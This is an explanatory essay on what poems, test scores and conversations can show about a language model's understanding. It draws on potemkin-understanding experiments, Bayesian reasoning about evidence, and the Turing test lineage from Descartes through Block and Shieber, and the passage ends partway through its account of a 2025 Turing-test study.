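# Inferring broad capacities of language models from narrow outputs

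## What is inferred when a poem or a conversation is taken as a sign of understanding?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Most people judge these systems by what they write. Someone who asks for a poem and gets a good one might conclude that the system understands what the poem is about. That person has inferred a broad capacity (an ability that would show itself across many different tasks) from a narrow output (one kind of product or test answer, such as a poem, a chat or a multiple-choice score). Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about when such an inference is sound.

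In *If a machine can make jokes and write poetry*, the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins (2026) describes asking Claude, Anthropic's language model, for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge. It produced one in seconds, followed by versions in the style of Burns, Keats and Kipling. He then gave it the text of a novel he was writing. He found its comments so subtle and sensitive that he credited it with understanding and told it that it was conscious, whether or not it knew it. Haggstrom observes in *On AI consciousness, the Turing test, solipsism and Richard Dawkins' new essay* that the conversation is all the evidence Dawkins has.

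### From one output to a capacity, and on to other outputs

Suppose a model writes a good sonnet about regret. A reader who concludes that the model understands regret has inferred a capacity from an output, because understanding seems the best explanation of the poem. Usually the reader then uses the inferred capacity to predict outputs that nobody has seen yet. If the model understands regret, it should also recognise regret in a story that never uses the word, distinguish it from disappointment, and give sensible advice to someone about to do something they will regret. People care whether the model understands regret mainly because of these predictions.

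Either step can fail on its own. The step from an output to a capacity fails when something other than that capacity produced the output. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe a test that presents a short argument and asks which of two statements is consistent with it. BERT, an early language model, scored close to human level. Researchers then found that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right answer. When they altered the questions to remove these cues, BERT scored roughly what guessing would. The step from the capacity to new outputs fails when the model has the capacity but it is narrower than its name suggests. For example, a model that handles regret well in lyric poems might handle it badly in a dispute over a will.

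A cautious reader can predict how well a model will write without inferring that it understands what it writes. If the model wrote a good sonnet about regret, it will probably write a good one about envy. A reader who reasons this way is using ordinary induction from similar cases, and is claiming much less than that the model understands.

People draw at least four conclusions from a poem like this, and each commits them to different expectations:

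- The model commands poetic form. It should write sound sonnets on other subjects and keep the metre when the rhymes are awkward.
- It understands regret, with the consequences given above.
- It can examine itself. The poem speaks as "I" about a thing done and wished undone, and the reader hears self-knowledge. The capacity in question is self-modelling: representing one's own behaviour, knowledge or internal states well enough to predict or report them. A model that had it should be able, for example, to forecast which questions it will get wrong.
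- It has moral insight. Regret often concerns a wrong done to somebody. The capacity here is moral reasoning, picking out the considerations that bear on a moral problem and weighing them, and it should extend to problems quite unlike the one in the poem.

The conclusion about form differs from the others because the poem directly demonstrates the ability. Anyone can count its fourteen lines and scan them. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) had already concluded that models had largely mastered a more basic skill, formal linguistic competence in English, which is the ability to produce fluent and grammatical language. The other conclusions are about something the poem doesn't show directly, so one has to ask what else could have produced the poem.

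### Why a language model writes like a person

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes two stages in building a language model. In pre-training, the model has to predict the next word or part of a word throughout an enormous body of text, including books, news articles, code and forum conversations. An automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation more probable. In post-training, developers use dialogues between a user and an assistant to adjust the numbers again, reinforcing helpful and accurate responses and discouraging harmful ones. The pre-training text comes largely from people and includes many sonnets, apologies, confessions and letters to former lovers. A program that predicts such text well can also produce text like it. Successful training would therefore lead one to expect a moving first-person lament,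 whether the model produces it through something like understanding or in some other way.

Marks and his co-authors report that a Claude model running a vending machine promised a customer delivery "in person" and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. Another Claude model, asked why humans crave sugar, wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". They think the model draws on the human characters in its training text and sometimes writes as though the assistant were one of them. A line about lying awake over an old quarrel could have the same origin, so it may not show that the model is examining itself.

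The fact that developers trained a model to predict words does not show that it understands nothing. Marks and colleagues point out that continuing a worked multiplication correctly requires the procedure for multiplying. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) makes the general point that we can infer little from the training objective about how a model meets it. Several quite different methods might accomplish next-word prediction.

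### Performance and competence

Much of this debate now relies on the distinction Noam Chomsky drew in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, the actual use of the language in concrete situations. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker unaffected by memory limits, distraction and slips. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, so a linguist has to infer the system of rules behind it. Chomsky added that speakers may be wrong about their own competence, and the same caution applies to any system's account of itself.

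Cognitive scientists have since extended the terms "performance" and "competence" beyond grammar. Performance is what a system does on a particular occasion, and competence is the underlying ability that explains it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates how the two can differ with the example of a student who passes an exam by cheating, without knowing the subject, and another who knows the subject but fails out of anxiety. So, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also holds, passing a single test does not establish a capacity, and failing one does not prove its absence. Someone who says that the model understands regret because it wrote the sonnet is inferring competence from performance.

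It is less clear whether the distinction between competence and performance suits language models. They are trained only on performance, the things people actually wrote. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) accepts that they model human performance but treats the question of competence as much harder. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) is more sceptical. People stumble over sentences such as "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught squeaked", and linguists usually attribute this to limited working memory rather than to the speaker's grasp of grammar. The paper argues that there is no reason to think more time or memory would change how current models behave on such sentences, so they lack the human kind of gap between competence and performance.

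That objection seems right about memory and time, but there is another gap between competence and performance that it doesn't address. A model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, and those probabilities can contain information that its answer to a direct question does not reveal. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposed locating competence in the probabilities and performance in the prompted behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* later applied the same idea to a false-belief test, which checks whether someone can keep track of another person's mistaken belief. A model that has only been pre-trained may be unable to answer in the required format but still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to the alternative endings. The distinction is therefore usable for models, provided that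 whoever uses it states where the competence is meant to lie.

### Three meanings of "understanding"

Two people who disagree about whether the model understands regret may mean different things by "understands." Potts, Icard, Portelance and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, separate what understanding is from how anyone could tell that a model has it. The word has at least three meanings in this debate, and each requires different evidence.

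Understanding regret may mean using the idea correctly across many tasks. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls this functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks. The paper argues that models have substantial abstraction and transfer but lack human-like understanding. A researcher can test for functional understanding without examining a model's internals, by giving it more tasks and more varied ones.

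**The right internal process.** In this sense, a system understands only if it reaches its correct answers in the right way. Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to consist in grasping connections, and look for it in the computations inside a model. Their clearest example is a 2023 experiment on a very small network that learned addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap round like hours on a clock, so that 55 + 71 = 13. At first the network answered every sum in its training set correctly but did badly on sums it had not seen. After around 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. The researchers examined the network and found that it had formed a compact circuit that added numbers by combining rotations on a circle. Its answers to the training sums were the same before and after this change, so an observer who saw only those answers could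 not have told whether the network had memorised them or was using a general method.

Larger models use less tidy mechanisms. To add 36 and 59, a version of Claude 3.5 combined a rough estimate of about 92 with separate mechanisms for the final digits. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a model contains a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from rote memory to general procedures, working in parallel. Behaviour that would justify crediting a person with understanding may therefore not justify crediting a model with it. Their argument is strongest for arithmetic and board games, because researchers know what the right procedure looks like in those cases, while nobody has a comparable specification for understanding regret.

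**Conscious grasp.** Some philosophers hold that understanding requires experience. In *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, David Bourget (2015) describes a person who sees no colours and who may believe that ripe tomatoes are red without grasping that they are. He argues that conscious experience explains the difference between believing and grasping better than the inferences a person can draw. On such a view, a system that had never felt regret might write about it flawlessly without grasping what it is. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) considers imaginary beings that behave as people do but experience nothing. Whether they understand depends on whether understanding requires consciousness or is only a matter of performance.

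Dawkins moves from reliable use to conscious grasp within a few paragraphs, an easy step to take because the two normally occur together in people. The word "understand" also leaves much room for interpretation. Mitchell and Krakauer report a 2022 survey in which language-technology researchers were asked whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of 480 respondents, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed, but each had to decide which sense was meant. Nearly all the evidence that researchers have gathered since then, from test scores to interventions on a model's internal workings, concerns reliable use and internal process. It reveals little about conscious grasp, because there is no accepted theory of consciousness to connect the measurements with experience.

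### How much a good sonnet is worth as evidence

An output supports the claim that a capacity is present to the extent that the output is more probable with the capacity than without it. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds after the sonnet = odds before × (probability of the sonnet with the capacity ÷ probability of the sonnet without it)

The figures in this example are invented. A reader starts out 50% confident that a writer has a broad understanding of regret. Suppose a writer with that understanding produces a good sonnet on request with probability 0.30, and a writer without it does so with probability 0.01. A good sonnet is then 30 times as likely to come from a writer with the understanding, and the reader's confidence should rise to about 97%. Now suppose the writer is a system that produces a good sonnet with probability 0.95 if it has the understanding and 0.90 if it lacks it.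 The ratio is now about 1.06, so even a word-for-word identical sonnet should raise the reader's confidence only to about 51%. A reader who starts at 10% would reach about 77% in the first case and stay near 10% in the second.

More good sonnets add little evidence. Even if ten of them were independent, the second pair of figures would raise a reader's confidence in the capacity only from 50% to about 63%. They are not independent, because whatever produced one good sonnet without the capacity will probably produce the next nine. A failure would be more informative here than a success, because a bad sonnet has probability 0.05 with the capacity and 0.10 without it, which halves the odds that the model has the capacity.

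The calculation also explains why a poem can overwhelm a reader and still be weak evidence of understanding. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) propose the term "linguistic pareidolia", after the habit of seeing faces in clouds, for the impression of a human-like mind that fluent and responsive language creates. A better poem makes a stronger impression, but the ratio depends on how easily a system could have written it without understanding.

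A system without command of poetic form seems very unlikely to write good sonnets on request. Training on centuries of writing about regret makes it more likely that a system could write convincingly about regret without understanding it, though nobody has measured how much more likely. A more telling test needs a task that a system without the capacity would probably fail. This is part of what psychologists mean by construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the capacity it is named after.

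## Why do a few answers tell us so much about a person, and do they tell as much about a model?

School exams are meant to be tests that a student who lacks the capacity being tested would fail. A game theory exam might include only ten of the countless questions an examiner could set, but a student who answers them well can usually answer the others. Developers now give language models many of the same exams and interpret the scores in much the same way. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask what must be true for that interpretation to be sound. They note that researchers drew narrower conclusions from the scores of earlier systems. For example, people don't conclude that a program understands vision just because it classifies X-rays accurately.

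### Keystones

Mancoridis and her co-authors treat a concept as a set of rules for sorting things, such as the rules that separate haikus from other poems. Let X be the set of all texts relevant to the concept, including possible definitions and examples of a haiku. An *interpretation* is a function f: X → {0, 1} that assigns 1 to texts classed as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, f*, is correct, and a person understands the concept if their interpretation is f*. Nobody can check this directly, because it would mean going through every text in X.

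Examiners manage with a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake in every haiku they write and every poem they judge. Suppose that F_h, the set of interpretations people can hold, has only three members: the correct interpretation, the 5-8-5 interpretation, and one on which any three-line poem is a haiku. An examiner can then find out who understands haikus by showing people a single 5-8-5 poem and asking whether it is a haiku. People with either wrong interpretation will say yes, so anyone who says no must hold the correct one.

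That poem is a *keystone*. Formally, a keystone is a minimal set S of texts such that any interpretation in F_h that agrees with f* on everything in S must be f*. Some concepts need several questions, because each rules out a different misunderstanding.

A language model could answer the same question correctly and still misunderstand haikus. Suppose F_l, the set of interpretations that models can have, includes one that sorts poems correctly except when they mention a bridge. A model with this interpretation correctly rejects the 5-8-5 poem and passes the test, but it misjudges every haiku about a bridge. No person misunderstands haikus in this way, so no examiner would have thought to test for it. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages of the Potemkin story, and they call each text that the model gets wrong a *potemkin*.

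They conclude that keystones are a valid test for models if F_l = F_h, that is, if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. Even if models had misunderstandings that people don't, the test would still be valid as long as every misunderstanding a model could have would make it fail. In the odds calculation for the sonnet, a person without the capacity has no chance of passing a true keystone, but a model without it has some unknown chance.

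A high score still supports a narrower prediction. A model that correctly answers 95% of a random sample of exam questions should answer about 95% of another sample from the same source. But people usually want to use models for other tasks, and predictions about those depend on the model having no potemkins.

In an example from Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The researchers then gave it a four-line poem in which the first line ended in "out" and the third was missing its last word. GPT-4o filled the gap with "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said no. A person who could explain the scheme and tell that the two words don't rhyme would normally have found a rhyme, or at least noticed that "soft" was not one.

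### How often models misuse concepts they can define

To find out how common such cases are, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They used definitions as keystones, on the view that a person who can define a haiku clearly has understood what it is. Each model defined each concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. For the concepts a model had defined correctly, they then set it three kinds of task:

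- **Classifying.** The model had to decide whether an example was a true instance of the concept. Economics doctoral students wrote the game-theory examples. For the biases, psychologists labelled posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
- **Generating.** The model had to produce an instance that met extra conditions, such as an example of a literary technique that involved friendship, used dialogue and included the word "gravity".
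- **Editing.** The model had to change an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance of the concept. It might have to complete a haiku with a missing section.

The *potemkin rate* is the share of these questions that a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly. Across all models it was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The classifying rate is not directly comparable with the other two. A model that guessed would classify half the examples correctly, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 stand for guessing. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that models misclassified about 27.5% of the examples. The researchers did not double the other two rates, so models failed about 40% of the generating and editing tasks.

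These averages hide large differences between domains. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when it generated or edited examples of psychological biases, while Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every generating task in game theory. Each of those results is based on about ten responses. The game-theory tasks also required more than understanding the concept. One task was to write a three-by-three payoff table with a stated number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse) and no number used twice. A student who understood Pareto optimality well might get that wrong. Game theory supplied 630 of the 791 editing responses, so the overall editing rate mostly reflects that domain.

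Another weakness of the bias results is that the right answers for the Reddit posts were the majority opinion of three psychologists. Whether a writer is "catastrophizing" is partly a matter of judgement. Models did worst at classifying these posts, with error rates between 31% and 41% before doubling. The game-theory examples have definite answers, and DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, misclassified only about 9% of them.

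### Models that disagree with themselves

Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables is wrong but consistent. To test whether models' mistakes were similarly consistent, the researchers asked nine models to produce true and false examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, they showed each model its own examples and asked whether each was an instance of the concept. On average, the second answer contradicted the first about 11% of the time (0.22 on the doubled scale). GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, and o3-mini, a later OpenAI model trained to reason, in under 2%.

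The second procedure for finding potemkins also has a model judge its own work, without human graders. It starts from a question in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. If the model answers correctly, it writes five more questions that depend on the same concept. It answers each one, and a fresh copy of the model grades the answer. Because a model might approve everything, the researchers also had it write a subtly wrong version of each answer, which the grader should reject.

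In one of their examples, a Claude model correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then invented a family reunion where one guest's father's grandfather was the brother of another guest's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered that the two guests were third cousins, but when it graded that answer, it marked it wrong.

Graders gave the wrong verdict in about 31% of cases. Mancoridis and colleagues double this figure, as before, and report a potemkin rate of 0.62. They regard the rate as a lower bound because it misses cases where the grader accepts a wrong answer. When the grader rejects an answer offered as correct, either the answer or the verdict is wrong, and either error is a mistake about the concept.

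The argument shows that the models made many mistakes, but not that people would never make the same kinds of mistakes. The new questions may be harder than the first one, and many people who can identify a second cousin are confused by third cousins. A model may also fail to write a convincingly wrong answer. If the answer is still correct and a grader accepts it, the potemkin rate rises even though the grader judged the concept correctly.

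The two measures also rank the models differently. o3-mini almost never contradicted itself about its own examples, yet its potemkin rate on the automated test was 0.66, higher than GPT-4o's 0.46. If both tests measured a single underlying lack of understanding, their rankings would probably be more similar.

### Can people use every concept they can define?

The experiment depends on the assumption that people who can define a concept understand it. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, calls this obviously wrong, because students memorise definitions to pass examinations without understanding them deeply. It adds that some people can give good examples of a concept they cannot define.

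The objection is easy to state in the formal framework. A student who can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium but cannot find one in a table of payoffs has an interpretation that is right about the definition and wrong about the examples. If such students exist, F_h contains that interpretation, and the definition is not a keystone for people. A model that makes the same mistakes then fails as some people do, so by the paper's definition its mistakes are not potemkins.

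Mancoridis and colleagues anticipate part of this. They accept that a teacher might not trust a student who states the quadratic formula until the student has applied it a few times. So they enlarged the keystone set to require up to four correct classifications as well as a correct definition, and checked whether the model then answered ten further questions correctly. Models did so for 19% of concepts after a correct definition alone, and for 40% after a correct definition and four correct classifications.

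The researchers call that gain modest, though the standard is a demanding one. A system that got each question right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get all ten right only about 35% of the time. More importantly, the larger sets were never tried on people. The researchers offer selected examples of errors that a person who understood the concept would not make, but they did not give the 32 concepts to a group of students and count. Without that comparison nobody can say how much of a 27.5% or 40% failure rate is peculiar to models. The LessWrong post makes the same complaint, although it doubts that people would fail 20 to 30% of the time and accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly. (Its own converted figures for generating and editing are too low, because it halves rates that the researchers had not doubled.)

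On the strict definition, a single wrong answer shows that a person's interpretation is not f*, so a poet who once miscounts the syllables in "fire" would not understand haikus. We avoid this conclusion about people by distinguishing competence from performance. Error rates as high as those in the experiment are hard to attribute to occasional slips, but the framework cannot distinguish a slip from a misunderstanding.

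Keystones are more useful if we treat them as a matter of degree, like the evidence from the sonnet. A student's correct definition can then be good evidence of understanding even though some students memorize definitions. A correct definition from the models in the experiment was poor evidence, because they defined nearly every concept correctly, including the many they went on to misuse. This conclusion does not depend on how people would have done on the tasks.

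### Whether newer models show the same gap

The models in the experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on newer ones. *CORE* (2025), a paper about training models in mathematics, describes a similar gap, but again in GPT-4o. When that model failed a multiple-choice exercise because of a conceptual error, the researchers asked it to describe the concept, and in most cases it did so accurately and completely.

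*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) provides the closest evidence on recent models. Three models had to infer the rules of an unfamiliar physical world and rewrite them in a form they could use, among other steps. Claude Opus 4.7 stated the rules correctly in all five of its trials, but in two of them it dropped or distorted a rule when rewriting them. This resembles the gap between defining a concept and using it. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually went wrong in stating the rules, while GPT-5.5 failed three trials, but at neither of these steps. The study shows that a recent model can state a rule correctly and then mishandle it, but five trials per model are too few to show how often this happens.

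### Producing without understanding

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that models, unlike people, may generate impressive work without understanding it equally well. Its experiments with text and images supported the idea, though the results varied by task. Science News reported in *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* that GPT-4 and other models often could not correctly answer questions about AI-generated text or images. Nouha Dziri, one of the researchers, told the magazine that for people, understanding is "a prerequisite" for generating the correct text.

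People can't always explain the rules they follow. Native speakers, for example, produce grammatical sentences without being able to explain the grammar. They are more likely to be able to answer questions about the content of what they write, and a person who has written a story can normally answer simple questions about it.

The 2023 result describes older models. In the later test of whether models agree with their own examples, GPT-4o rejected about a third of its examples and o3-mini rejected almost none, which suggests that this kind of gap can shrink. However, agreement is only part of understanding, because a model could accept its own bad examples every time.

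### How people predict a model's next answer

People use a few answers to decide what to trust a model with, whether or not those answers are good evidence about it. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people generalize from such answers. Participants in an online survey estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law and economics to logic puzzles. They call the pattern in the revisions the *human generalization function*, which gives a person's belief that a model will answer question x correctly after seeing its answer to question x′.

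For most pairs of questions chosen at random, participants did not change their estimate. For example, a correct answer about a television sitcom does not make people expect correct arithmetic. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change people's estimates, and trained several programs to predict which ones would. Given one pair that had changed people's estimates and one that had not, the best program, a version of BERT, rated the first as more likely to do so about 81% of the time. A formula that used only whether the model's first answer was right managed 60%. People therefore generalise in a fairly regular way that depends on what the questions are about. BERT's predictions also suggested that people revise their estimates more readily after a wrong answer than after a right one.

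Regular habits of this kind can still mislead. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model A can do nothing else, while Model B can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Model B is at least as good as Model A on every question.

Suppose a user has 100 questions of each of the three kinds. He tries Model A, finds that it can only do arithmetic, and gives it only the arithmetic questions. It answers all 100 correctly. He then sees Model B solve a multivariable calculus problem. Everyone he has met who could do that could also do single-variable calculus, so he gives Model B all 300 questions. It answers 200 correctly. Its accuracy is therefore only two-thirds, lower than Model A's, even though it is the more capable model.

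The better model for him depends on how much harm a mistake does. If each correct answer adds 1 and each mistake subtracts c, Model A is worth 100 to him and Model B is worth 200 − 100c. The two are equal when c is 1. If a mistake does more harm than a correct answer does good, as it easily might in medicine or engineering, he is better off with the weaker model, Model A.

The user's inference would have been a good one about a person. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Courses in multivariable calculus also assume knowledge of single-variable calculus. Real models sometimes break such expectations. Llama-2 70B, an older model from Meta, correctly answered that Hume based morality on sympathy, but answered incorrectly when asked which of two scenarios was clearly wrong: stabbing someone, or taking away a son's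 games because he had skipped school. Participants who saw a model answer the Hume question correctly became more confident that it could answer the second question too.

The researchers used BERT to estimate what people would believe about each of eight real models after seeing one of its answers, then scored how well those beliefs matched what the model could do. When mistakes and correct answers counted equally, the beliefs matched GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569 against 0.466 for Alpaca, a much smaller model. They then weighted mistakes so heavily that a sensible user would rely on a model only if at least 99% sure its answer was right. Under this weighting, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca highest, at 0.392. People were slightly too ready to trust GPT-4 on questions it would get wrong.

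The difference at the top of that scale is very small and rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on beliefs that BERT estimated, so it is weak evidence that more capable models are generally more dangerous to rely on. The models are also old, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with newer ones. The researchers expected people's habits of generalising to change as they learned more about what models can do. The survey also didn't ask participants to judge another person's answers, so it cannot show whether they treated the model as they would treat a person.

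## What can a conversation prove about the system that holds it?

A model can answer every question on a fixed exam correctly and still get a new one wrong. A conversation seems harder to fake because the questioner can change the subject, ask for an example or go back to an odd remark from earlier, and the system has to respond sensibly each time. Philosophers have argued for nearly four centuries about whether anything could converse this way without being able to think.

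In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), René Descartes imagined machines that looked and acted like people, and proposed two ways to tell them apart from real ones. The first was to talk to them. He could easily imagine a machine that cried out in pain when touched in one place and asked what you wanted when touched in another, but he did not believe a machine could vary its words enough to answer whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can. The second was to see how they handled many different tasks. A machine might do some things as well as people or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it was not acting from knowledge.

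Both tests rest on the same reasoning. Descartes called reason a "universal instrument", useful on every occasion, whereas a machine needs a specific arrangement of parts for each action. He thought no machine could in practice have enough arrangements to deal with everything that happens in life, so anything that can deal with all of it must have reason. Success at one task is not evidence of reason. A clock measures time more exactly than any person, and animals that outdo us at some tasks show no skill in others. On this view, a conversation is good evidence of reason only because it can turn to any subject.

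### Turing's game and Dennett's quick probe

The mathematician Alan Turing made conversation into a formal test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). In the game he started from, which Proudfoot describes in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. In the version that became standard, a judge converses with a person and a machine that both claim to be human, and the machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* cites archival evidence that Turing knew of Descartes's language test when he wrote the paper.

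Turing wanted this game to replace the question of whether machines can think. He argued that questions and answers could cover almost any field of human activity, and that if we could not tell a machine from a person, we would have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. He thought passing was enough to show intelligence but not necessary for it. He also predicted that by about the year 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a separate prediction, though people often treat it as the pass mark.

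A conversation covers only a tiny part of what a thinking being can do. Turing therefore had to assume that nothing could win the imitation game without also being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things. The philosopher Daniel Dennett spelled this out in his 1985 essay *Can Machines Think?* and called it the quick-probe assumption.

Dennett illustrated it with a quick test for a great city. On a randomly chosen day, a visitor should be able to hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a certain French fish dish for lunch. A city that offers all of these will normally offer much else. But a small town could pass by hiring some musicians, a few basketball players and a cook, and renting a Rembrandt, so the test works only if nobody prepares for it. Dennett thought an unrestricted conversation was a much safer test, because a machine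 would have to be ready for any subject. He also thought people badly underestimate how large a task this is.

### Block's table of replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) describes a machine that could discuss any subject without thinking. Programmers would first list every conversation that could be typed in an hour in which one party always responds sensibly. The list is enormous but finite, because English has a limited number of words and a person can type only so many of them in an hour. To give the machine a consistent personality, the programmers might write the replies that Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would have given. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. After the judge replies, it looks for conversations that begin with those three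 sentences, and so on.

The machine can respond sensibly to anything the judge types, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it in advance. Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but we can't learn from them how well he plays.

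Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He claims that some ways of producing the right replies, such as looking them all up, do not involve intelligence. He does not require the process to resemble ours, and he would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently.

Nobody could build the full table. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, the number of possible sequences of 300 words is

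20,000³⁰⁰ = 10^(300 × 4.301) ≈ 10^1,290

Most of these sequences are gibberish. But Claude Shannon estimated that English text carries roughly five bits of information per word. At that rate, about 2^1,500, or 10^450, of the sequences are plausible, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

Block made a similar calculation, got 10^1,500 conversations for an hour's test, and replied that the size does not matter. He was arguing against the claim that intelligence simply is the capacity to respond sensibly, and a counterexample to a definition only has to be conceivable. That seems right, but someone who treats a good conversation as evidence of intelligence, rather than as its definition, needs to rule out only the alternatives that could actually exist.

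### Ruling out the table

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) develops this reply. In an interactive proof, one party convinces another by answering unpredictable questions. Suppose Peter claims that two complicated networks of points and lines are different, not the same network drawn in two ways. Victoria cannot check this herself. She secretly chooses one network, redraws it with the points shuffled, and asks Peter which one she started from. If the networks differ, Peter can work out the answer every time. If they are the same, he can only guess, with about one chance in a million of guessing right 20 times in a row.

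Shieber applies the same idea to conversation. He suggests, for example, that a system has a general capacity to converse if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible lines of questioning. If a judge picks k of these at random, the probability that a system without this capacity would respond sensibly to at least three-quarters of them is less than e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 when k is 100 and about 1 in 10^27 when k is 1,000.

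A lookup table could have the capacity only by storing replies to a large share of all possible conversations, whose number grows exponentially with length. Physicists have estimated that the universe can hold at most about 10^120 bits, and Shieber generously allows 10^200. The base-2 logarithm of 10^200 is about 670, so a table that filled the universe would be too small for conversations longer than about 670 bits, or 140 words. Speaking that many words takes less than a minute. If 10^200 were too low by a factor of 10^1,000, a conversation of about 800 words would still be too long for the table.

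Shieber claims to have answered only Block's objection, and accepts that another argument might show that an unintelligent system could pass. His calculation also depends on the judge sampling from the whole range of possible questions. A judge who keeps to subjects the system handles well learns nothing about the rest. Someone who reads the transcript may not know how the judge chose the questions, so Shieber holds that a conversation proves much less to a reader than to the judge. Readers of Dawkins's exchanges with Claude are in this weaker position. Dawkins chose his own questions, but the ones he describes were mostly about poems and his novel, far from a random sample.

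### Does a trained network fall under the objection?

Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B has about 405 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 bits each, they hold about 6.5 × 10^12 bits. By Shieber's reasoning, a table of that size could cover conversations of only about 43 bits, or nine words. The model can converse for thousands of words, so it cannot be using a complete table. Training compresses an enormous body of text into numbers that the model reuses across replies, and the model can respond to sentences that nobody has written before.

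Block's table is therefore a poor description of a language model, and Shieber's reply rules out a kind of lookup that few people suspect models of using. Block also allows that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems could have its own intelligence, even if it owed much to its designers. The dispute about language models is largely over whether they have such mechanisms and how general those mechanisms are.

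His wider point, that very different processes can produce the same replies, does apply to them. Block suggests that a machine with a modest number of stored conversations and some conversational tricks might do as well as most people, because people misread questions, get bored and ramble. Something similar could happen in a language model, where Beckmann and Queloz describe a "motley mix" of rote memory and general procedures. A model may answer a familiar question largely by echoing its training text, so its answer to an unusual question reveals more about its general procedures. How much a conversation shows therefore depends heavily on what the judge asks.

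### From ELIZA to GPT-4.5

People credited computers with understanding long before language models existed. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning them into questions. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Block recounts that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to ELIZA in private. Block adds that the program rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do.

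Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, report what they consider the first time a machine has passed a standard three-party Turing test. In this version, judges can compare the machine directly with a person, and they had previously identified older language models more than 90% of the time. Some earlier experiments used an easier version in which each judge talked to only one partner. *Who are you?* describes one with over 1.5 million players, who chatted for two minutes and recognised a bot 60% of the time.

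Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In each game, a judge used a split screen to exchange text messages with a person and a machine at once, then decided which was the person. Games lasted up to five minutes, with a median of 4.2 minutes and eight messages.

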